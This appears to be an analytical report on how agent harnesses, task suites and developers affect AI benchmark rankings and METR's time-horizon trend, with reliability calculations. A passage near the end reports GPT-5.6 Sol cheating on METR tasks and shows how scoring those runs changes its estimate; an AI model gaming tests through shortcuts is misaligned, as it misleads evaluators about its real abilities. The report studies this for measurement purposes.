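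METR estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the test data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the two harnesses were equal. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. This suggests an advantage for Triframe, METR's own harness, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without seeing major improvements.

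The researcher looked for faults that could have lowered the commercial harnesses' scores. Some correct answers had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so he rescored them. He also worried that the token limits, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, were too low. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit, but its preliminary time horizon barely changed when he raised the limit to 32 million.

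METR's versions of the two products were still rough, and the researcher thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve the results. Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks run without human input. OpenAI also has a version of GPT-5 for coding, GPT-5-Codex, which might do better in Codex, but the researcher doubted it would more than double the time horizon.

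Even an effect well below a doubling would matter on a trend chart. METR's original paper reported that horizons doubled every 207 days. At that rate, a harness that made horizons 1.3 times as long would add the equivalent of 78 days of progress. The share of bootstrap samples in which one harness came out ahead doesn't measure the size of its lead, so a share near 50% does not rule out an effect of that size. It does make a very large advantage for Claude Code unlikely on these tasks.

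The test also did not show whether the commercial harnesses work better with their own companies' models, because METR tried each with only one model family. To find out, someone would have to run Claude models in Codex and GPT models in Claude Code as well.

METR found preliminary evidence that its two general harnesses suit different models. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR originally built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, though the researcher considers it suited to reasoning models in general. If this pattern holds, running every model in the same one of these harnesses would put either GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 at a disadvantage.

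METR's result is compatible with the large gap on ARC-AGI-3. ReAct and Triframe let an agent work through long software tasks with suitable tools, so a commercial harness had less to add, whereas the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 withheld the model's own earlier reasoning. METR's result is harder to reconcile with the 9.5-point gap on SWE-bench Pro, which involves the same model and commercial harness, though the tasks and the comparison harness differ. SEAL may suit Opus 4.5 less well than ReAct does, but nobody has published a test of all three harnesses on the same tasks.

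### Is a shared harness neutral?

The argument for a shared harness is that it tests every model under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety runs all models on SWE-bench Pro in one simple harness, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, and warns that tailoring one to each model can turn into tuning for the test.

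In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend a shared harness in more detail. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in office work, images and video, and professional conversations. The harness uses ideas from Claude Code and other products, but has no prompt, retry rule or code specific to one model. They decided against testing models inside commercial products because those products change with each release, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

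Ye and colleagues also had to consider whether the harness favours Claude models, since its design draws on Claude Code and those models did well. They argue that it does not, partly because other families lead on several measures. On the conversation tasks, for example, the best Claude models solved 89.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiMo V2 Pro solved 92.1%. This is weak evidence, because a harness could add five points to every Claude score and Claude could still trail on some measures.

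Their other argument concerns rejected tool calls. If the harness required a call style peculiar to Claude, it should reject more calls from other models. It rejected 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's calls and 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but only 1.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 1.3% of GLM 5 Turbo's. This makes a large bias in the call format unlikely. Still, both Claude models were among the six with the fewest rejections, GPT-5.4 was not, and the average for all 14 models was 3.3%. Rejection rates also don't show whether the instructions or the order of steps suit one family better.

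Ye and colleagues checked another part of their set-up with a stronger method, which was to replace it. In the conversation tasks, a Claude model played the user and judged the answers, so it might have favoured its own family. They substituted Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.4, and retested three models. Claude Opus 4.6 led by 2.6 points with the Claude judge, 5.3 with Gemini and 2.6 with GPT-5.4, so the Claude judge does not seem to have helped it. Replacing the harness in the same way would test their claim about neutrality directly.

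A harness can also affect model families' scores differently when it connects to every model through the same API format. Many evaluators use OpenAI's older Chat Completions format because nearly every company supports it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic offers only some of its features through that format. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own format and the common one. These are companies' claims about their own products, but they suggest that a common format can lower several families' scores by different amounts.

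The same issue came up on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize answered OpenAI's July complaint by saying that a standard approach without developer-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older format that lacked features OpenAI's models needed. Both positions are reasonable. ARC Prize wants to measure what a model can do when it must decide for itself what to remember, while OpenAI wants to measure how well its model works with the memory it trained with.

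### Testing each model in its best harness

OpenAI recommends evaluating its models with the settings used in its own products, since those best match how people use the models. This makes sense for finding out what current AI systems can do. A low score in a bare harness offers little reassurance about a dangerous capability if customers can buy the same model in a much better harness. Epoch AI likewise says that assessing the most advanced capabilities requires testing models in leading products such as Claude Code.

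It is hard to decide which harness is best. A developer may spend months improving a harness for its own models, while an evaluator spends a few days on everyone else's. Differences between model families would then partly reflect this difference in effort. The measured trend would also be too steep if evaluators worked harder on the newest models than they had on older ones.

When evaluators choose the harness with the highest score, luck inflates that score, as it does record scores. If they try more harnesses on newer models, the trend looks too steep. METR avoids this problem by choosing the harness on a small, separate set of tasks, though having fewer tasks may make the choice less accurate.

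A shared harness can bias a trend in the other direction. If developers increasingly train their models to use retained reasoning or specialised tools, an old harness without those features will understate progress in the systems people use. A best-harness trend, by contrast, can rise even if the models stay the same, because it includes improvements in the surrounding software.

Shared harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. An analyst who plots scores from before and after the upgrade would need bridging runs of the same models on both versions, even though every score comes from the same evaluator.

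ARC Prize now reports labeled scores from both of its harnesses, so readers can plot a separate trend for each once there are enough results. For the Provider Adapter trend, ARC Prize would have to run older models in that harness on the same secret games. Readers can't add GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% to that trend, because OpenAI measured it on the public games with its own software.

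## Whether a ranking made with one harness holds under another

An evaluator who runs every model in one shared harness gets a ranking, but another harness may produce a different one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on the same 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. They solved these percentages of the tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
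|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 points in PI. By a rough calculation, that 38-point swing has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, even though it is the largest swing among several possible comparisons. The same two models rank at the bottom in every harness.

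Li and colleagues read the run records and found that much depended on how a harness handles failures. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra avoided this by setting its own limit on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them Kimi K3's.

The order was more stable in other comparisons. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a Claude Opus model, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order on 36 AI research tasks whether they ran in Claude Code, OpenCode or their own developers' harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last in all three, but the order in between changed. Averaged over two runs,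 HY4-Preview solved 4.5 more tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in one harness and 4.5 fewer in another.

Liu and Han also reran models with nothing changed. This typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as changing the harness did. Some apparent reversals in ranking are therefore noise. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, is a borderline case. One Qwen model ranked first in one harness and last in another, but the models' scores were close, and the test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07.

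### Which differences count as signal

*Generalizability theory* offers a way to estimate how well a ranking would hold up. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurements, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to AI agents. The method splits the variation in results into parts:

- **Model:** some models do better on average.
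- **Task:** some tasks are harder for every system.
- **Harness:** some harnesses raise every model's results.
- **Model-by-task:** some models are unusually good at particular tasks.
- **Model-by-harness:** some models benefit more from a particular harness.
- **Task-by-harness:** some harnesses help more on particular tasks.
- **Residual:** everything else, including luck in a single attempt.

Hardy and colleagues measure the size of each part as a variance in log-odds of success. Whether a part counts as signal or noise depends on the claim. An advantage that a model has only in one harness is signal to a company choosing a coding product, because the company wants the best system, but it is noise to someone who wants to know which model is better in general. *AI Cartography* (2026), an earlier paper by Hardy and others, similarly treats a model's advantage on one benchmark as error when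 the aim is to rank models across several.

For ranking models, the reliability formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT / n_T + V_MH / n_H + V_R / (n_T × n_H))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT the model-by-task variance, V_MH the model-by-harness variance, and V_R the residual variance. n_T is the number of tasks and n_H the number of harnesses. The formula assumes that every model attempts every task in every harness. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the averages the models would get over all tasks and harnesses of the kind sampled.

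The task and harness variances are missing because a hard task or a good harness shifts every model's score equally, which doesn't change their order. A harness with almost no average effect can still reorder the models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses. The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But one harness, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

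### A worked example

Suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 1, V_MH is 0.5 and V_R is 3.29. The last value is π²/3, the standard residual variance for pass-or-fail results in log-odds. With 100 tasks and one harness,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.65

Other designs give:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 |

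Adding tasks barely improves reliability because the model-by-harness term stays at 0.5, while adding a second harness halves that term. Running 50 tasks in two harnesses takes as many runs as 100 tasks in one, but gives a more reliable ranking. If scores are normally distributed, a ranking with a reliability of 0.65 puts a randomly chosen pair of models in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a reliability of 0.78.

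When each model runs in a different harness, as on many public leaderboards, the harness variance no longer cancels out. Let that variance be 0.5 and the task-by-harness variance be 1. For ranking systems, the results contain 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 units of signal and (1 + 1 + 3.29) / 100 = 0.053 units of noise, so the reliability is 0.97. If a reader uses the same results to rank models, only one of those two units is signal, and the reliability falls to 0.49.

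Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. An analysis of variance of Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 results gives a ranking from one harness, on those same tasks, a reliability of about 0.86 for all five models and about 0.39 for the top three. Leaving out the two weakest models removes most of the variance between models but none of the disagreement between harnesses about Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These are rough figures from a few models, and some of the disagreement is due to chance.

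### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues took most of their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under standardised conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 runs of 9 models at the project's launch. The later version that Hardy and colleagues used has 29,923 runs, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model), 13 harnesses and 9 benchmarks.

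They estimated these reliabilities for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Models | Pairings tested | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
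| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Reliability for ranking systems is high on every benchmark, from 0.935 to 0.994, but for ranking models it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. The published variances imply that the model figures apply to a ranking made with a single harness. By the same conversion as before, such a ranking puts a random pair of models in the right order about 63% of the time at the lowest reliability and about 87% at the highest.

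Hardy and colleagues also estimated the correlation between models' scores when two harnesses run the same models on the same tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the estimate is 0.852, with a 95% interval of 0.631 to 0.947. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, it is 0.151, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.577. At 0.151, two harnesses would rank a random pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the interval is so wide that the real agreement could be moderate.

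Using unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, using both unlimited tasks and a second harness would raise it to about 0.27.

Using several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding a second harness. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their average variances imply a reliability of about 0.45 for 100 tasks on one benchmark in one harness, 0.54 with a second harness, and 0.72 with nine benchmarks and one harness.

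Part of the reason is that a model's advantage in a harness often doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. In the pooled data, advantages specific to one benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.55 log-odds, compared with 0.36 for those that hold across benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that the best harness changed between benchmarks for four of their five models. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each pairing of model and harness finished a run properly. Some pairings exceeded the rate predicted from the averages for their model and harness on one benchmark but fell below the predicted rate on another.

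As a check, Hardy and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis on the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, with nine models and four harnesses. They could use only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks, but the results also favoured spreading tasks over many benchmarks.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

The study is a preprint, and its data contain few direct comparisons between harnesses. Six of the nine benchmarks have two harnesses and the other three have three. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models and 14 model-harness pairings, so exactly one model ran in both harnesses, and only two models did on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

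When nearly every model runs in only one harness, the data can't separate a model's general ability from its advantage in that harness. The Bayesian method that Hardy and colleagues use still produces an estimate because it starts from a *prior*, a range of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. They gave the same prior to the variance in general ability and the variance in harness-specific advantage. If the data contained no information about how to divide the variation between the two, the method would therefore tend to split it about equally, which would make the reliability roughly 0.5.

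The reliability estimate for SWE-bench Verified Mini depends heavily on the statistical method. The Bayesian method attributes 14% of the variation in results to models and 13% to model-by-harness effects, which implies a reliability of about 0.52 with unlimited tasks. A conventional method without priors, which Hardy and colleagues also tried, gives 27% and 4%, which implies a reliability of about 0.87. On USACO, the conventional method finds no variance between models, which would make the reliability zero. Hardy and colleagues argue that conventional methods can wrongly shrink variances to zero when many model-harness pairings are missing, so neither set of numbers is very trustworthy for these two benchmarks. The estimate for CORE-Bench Hard depends less on the method.

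The choice of harnesses may also exaggerate the disagreement. Most of the benchmarks were run with one general-purpose harness and one built for that benchmark. Two well-developed general harnesses, like METR's ReAct and Triframe, might produce more similar rankings. But SciCode's high reliability may overstate how stable its published ranking is. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, and for low scores the log-odds calculation gives higher reliabilities than raw percentages do.

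Testing every model in every harness can still give an imprecise answer. Gringras did this with six models and collected 60,112 scored answers. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

### From rankings to trends

Hardy and colleagues studied rankings at a single point in time and did not include release dates, so any conclusion about trends is an inference. If every model on a chart runs in the same harness and the harness raises every score equally, the slope of the trend doesn't change. If the effect varies between models but is unrelated to release date, the estimated slope is right on average but less precise.

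In Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates, the two kinds of model-by-harness advantage together have a standard deviation of about 0.66 log-odds on a single benchmark. For 12 models released at equal intervals over two years, that alone would give the slope a standard error of about 0.3 log-odds a year, and adding tasks would not reduce it. If models gained 1 log-odds a year, equivalent to rising from 50% to 73%, the standard error would be nearly a third of the trend.

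An effect that drifts with release date is more harmful because it biases the slope, as in the earlier invented example of harness 2, and the standard error doesn't reflect that bias. Testing in a second harness would reveal the drift only if that harness didn't favour newer models in the same way.

Liu and Han's results include a possible example. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the replacement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both models attempted the 45 hard tasks in all three harnesses. These are the average numbers of tasks solved:

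| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −3 |
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +3 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +18 |

The newer model looks slightly worse, slightly better or much better, depending on the harness. The older model was run only once in mini-SWE-agent and once in OpenCode, and Liu and Han estimate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a dozen-point difference between harnesses only about half the time. The choice of harness may therefore affect the comparison less than these results suggest, but it could still easily distort a trend fitted to a few recent models.

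Models released over a long period differ in ability much more than the 54 on the leaderboard, many of which have similar abilities. If the variance between models in the worked example were 9 instead of 1, the reliability with 100 tasks and one harness would be 0.94 instead of 0.65. A long-run trend can therefore be sound even if reliability among current models is low. Low reliability matters more for claims that progress has sped up in the past year.

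Charts that mix harnesses have an additional problem, because the average differences between harnesses no longer cancel out. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the harnesses' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.79 log-odds, almost the same as the 0.78 between models. The 95% interval for the harness standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so a typical change of harness could have almost no effect or a larger effect than a typical change of model.

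## Developer and harness effects in METR's time-horizon series

METR's chart combines models from several developers, and METR chooses a harness for each model, so both model family and harness could distort the chart's slope. METR also changed its task suite twice in 2026, in January and November.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published the latest results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons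 double roughly every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures fit METR's earlier ones reasonably well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, horizons rose 3.3-fold in the seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release, doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different suites.

Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, counts as a speedup depends on which earlier estimate it is compared with. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated about seven months, so the doubling time has nearly halved since then. Newsroom America instead gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which makes the pace look steady. Compared with METR's fastest estimate from January, which was 89 days for models released since 2024, 110 days looks like a slowdown. A fair comparison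 needs the same starting date and the same tasks.

METR also included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling time is therefore weak evidence about work without a checkable answer.

With the January suite, METR published error intervals and ran some models under both the old and new set-ups. Those results let us estimate the developer and harness effects.

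### Which developers supply the points

All the models on the chart from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) are OpenAI's, and so is GPT-4, from March 2023. The first four years of the trend therefore show one developer's progress. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic took turns in the lead:

| Model | Release | Developer | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | OpenAI | 40 minutes |
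| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | OpenAI | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | Anthropic | at the suite's 16-hour limit |

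The figures for o1, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the others come from METR. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, also set a record on the old suite, with a time horizon of 173 minutes compared with GPT-5's 138.

Anthropic's arrival does not seem to have changed the slope of the long-run trend. On the old suite, OpenAI's horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 12 doublings in six and a half years, or one every 197 days. METR's fitted trend for all developers has a doubling time of 196 days. The close match is partly luck, since the OpenAI figure uses only two models and GPT-2's horizon is rounded, but a large developer effect would probably have produced a visible gap.

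Changing developers can distort a trend more over a short window. If Anthropic's models had horizons 1.3 times as long as OpenAI's at any given date, and replaced OpenAI's models halfway through a two-year chart, the change would add about 0.28 doublings a year to the measured trend. That would be an error of about 10%, since METR's trend since 2023 is 2.8 doublings a year.

Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have little influence on the chart. From March 2025 to May 2026, METR logged the addition of eight models from OpenAI, six from Anthropic, two each from Google and DeepSeek, one each from xAI and Moonshot, and an unspecified number of Qwen models. METR added the first Google model in the log, Gemini 3 Pro, in February 2026.

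METR gives priority to models whose results will inform an assessment of risks from autonomous AI, and it doesn't promise to cover every model. It sometimes tests a model for research or out of curiosity. When it moved to the January suite, it left out some models because they had been far behind the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. Leaving them out is a sensible way to save effort when tracking the frontier, but it would not suit a trend for the whole field.

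### A harness chosen for each model

Kwa and colleagues ran most models in the same basic harness but modified it for o1-preview and o1, which had trouble using its tools. METR now adjusts the harness for every new model.

The adjustments help METR measure what each model can do, but they also make the results less comparable across models. If the modified harness raised o1's score, it also raised METR's estimate of progress up to December 2024 and lowered its estimate of progress from o1 to the next models. A trend fitted to all the models would change less.

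Developer and harness effects are also hard to separate. METR measured a horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct, so the harnesses could account for part of the gap. METR's test of Claude Code and Codex did not run both models in the same harness, so it doesn't resolve this.

METR has much better evidence on its move from Vivaria to Inspect, the software underneath these harnesses. It ran five models in both on the old tasks, and three of them in both on the new tasks. These are their horizons in minutes:

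| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, the two OpenAI models' horizons fell by 35% and 17% in Inspect, and METR found that the drop in their task scores was statistically significant. Among the Claude models, two horizons rose and one fell, and METR found no significant change in their scores. This looks like an interaction between model family and software, which could make one developer appear to improve faster.

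Results on the new tasks give little support for that reading. o3's horizon was slightly longer in Inspect, and GPT-4o's was only a minute shorter. METR also compared scores task by task and found a significant difference on only three of the 170 tasks, fewer than chance would usually produce. The move to Inspect may have hurt GPT-4o and o3 on the old suite, but a general penalty for OpenAI's models seems unlikely.

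### What re-estimating 14 models repaired

METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. This avoided most of the distortion that would have come from testing older models only on the old tasks and newer models only on the new ones.

The GPT-4 version from November 2023 shows how much this mattered. Its horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5 came out two years later, and its horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time between the two models depends on which estimates an analyst uses:

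| GPT-4 estimate | Opus 4.5 estimate | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite | Old suite | 147 |
| Old suite | New suite | 143 |
| New suite | New suite | 116 |

An analyst who kept the old GPT-4 score would have missed nearly all of the change, because it came mostly from the older model.

The repair did not cover every model. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because their harness would have needed major changes, so its long-run trend still uses their old estimates. METR ran o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew those models. The combined old and new estimates still give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019.

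For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, a 20% reduction. The number of doublings a year therefore rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress.

At least three things changed between those two estimates: the tasks, the software and the selection of models. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, leaving 102 unchanged tasks in a suite of 228. For 26 of the updated tasks, it revised the estimate of how long a person needs, which can change a model's horizon even if the model performs the same.

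METR thinks the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in horizons, and its own runs allow a rough check. GPT-4o and o3, released 11 months apart, completed all four combinations of tasks and software. The doubling times between them are:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 101 days | 91 days |
| New tasks | 79 days | 74 days |

Changing only the software shortens the doubling time by 10 days on the old tasks and 5 on the new ones. Changing only the tasks shortens it by 22 days in Vivaria and 17 in Inspect. This agrees with METR's account, but two models are too few to confirm it, and METR rounded GPT-4o's horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes.

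Random error could also account for much of the shift. The new estimate of 131 days falls within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that these intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, but its two suites overlap heavily, so a difference this large is somewhat more surprising than the intervals suggest. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

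### Is Anthropic improving faster than OpenAI?

In the January results, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes, and GPT-5, released 113 days later, had one of 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 137 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. These figures suggest that Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI, but the confidence intervals are far too wide to establish that.

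METR's ranges are 74 to 201 minutes for o3, 117 to 480 for GPT-5, 32 to 106 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. If these are 95% intervals on a log scale, the standard error of each horizon, in doublings, is approximately

standard error = log₂(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92

For GPT-5 this is 0.52 doublings. Combining the errors for each pair of models, as if they were independent, and dividing by the time between releases gives these growth rates:

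| Developer | Doublings a year | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.7 | 2.1 | −1.4 to 6.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The difference is 0.6 doublings a year, with a standard error of 2.3. OpenAI's interval includes zero growth because its two models came out less than four months apart.

The errors are not independent, because all four models attempted the same suite. An unusually easy set of long tasks would raise several horizons together, so the growth rates are probably more precise than the table suggests. But the standard error of the difference would have to be about eight times smaller for a gap of 0.6 to be significant.

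The choice of models and suite can also reverse the order:

| Models | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 204 | 137 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to GPT-5 | 159 | 109 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 115 | 113 |

On the new suite, OpenAI's time horizon grows more slowly than Anthropic's if the comparison starts with o3 and slightly faster if it starts with GPT-4. Switching suites hardly changed Anthropic's growth rate but cut OpenAI's doubling time by about a third. On the old suite, a comparison of models from January to November 2025 would have shown Anthropic improving much faster than OpenAI. Most of that gap disappeared on the new suite, although the models were the same.

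### How far a single point can move

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. By the formula above, the estimate's standard error is nearly one doubling, about the size of the model's lead over GPT-5.2, the previous record-setter. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee thinks the Opus 4.6 result did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating in early 2026.

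The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When there are few such tasks, the data are compatible with a curve that crosses 50% far beyond the longest tasks. The longer tasks METR added in January helped with earlier models such as Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

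Besides random error, the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on how METR fits the curve and which tasks it includes. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, but the figure fell to about 12 when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. METR also found that excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon by 40%, which would bring it to about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 may have seen material about those tasks in training, or it may be better at that kind of task. If public tasks raised only the newest models' estimates, the measured trend would be too steep.

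GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 110 days.

The scoring rule can therefore decide which developer seems to be ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from several months earlier, if its time horizon is 11.3 hours, but far ahead if it is 71 hours. If one company's models cheat more often than another's, the way cheating is scored creates a developer effect that running more tasks won't remove. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring useful work, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not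 found a shortcut.

METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at the 16-hour limit, where METR could not measure it well. Anyone fitting a trend has to treat that point as a rough lower bound, because taking it as an exact score of 16 hours could make progress look slower than it was.

### The critics' objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. METR had acknowledged the first problem itself. Its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

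The contractors METR timed are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a leading university. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the contractors lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates.

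These are good reasons to distrust a statement such as "this model can do 12 hours of work". They matter less for the slope, because an error shared by all the horizons doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed a task. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

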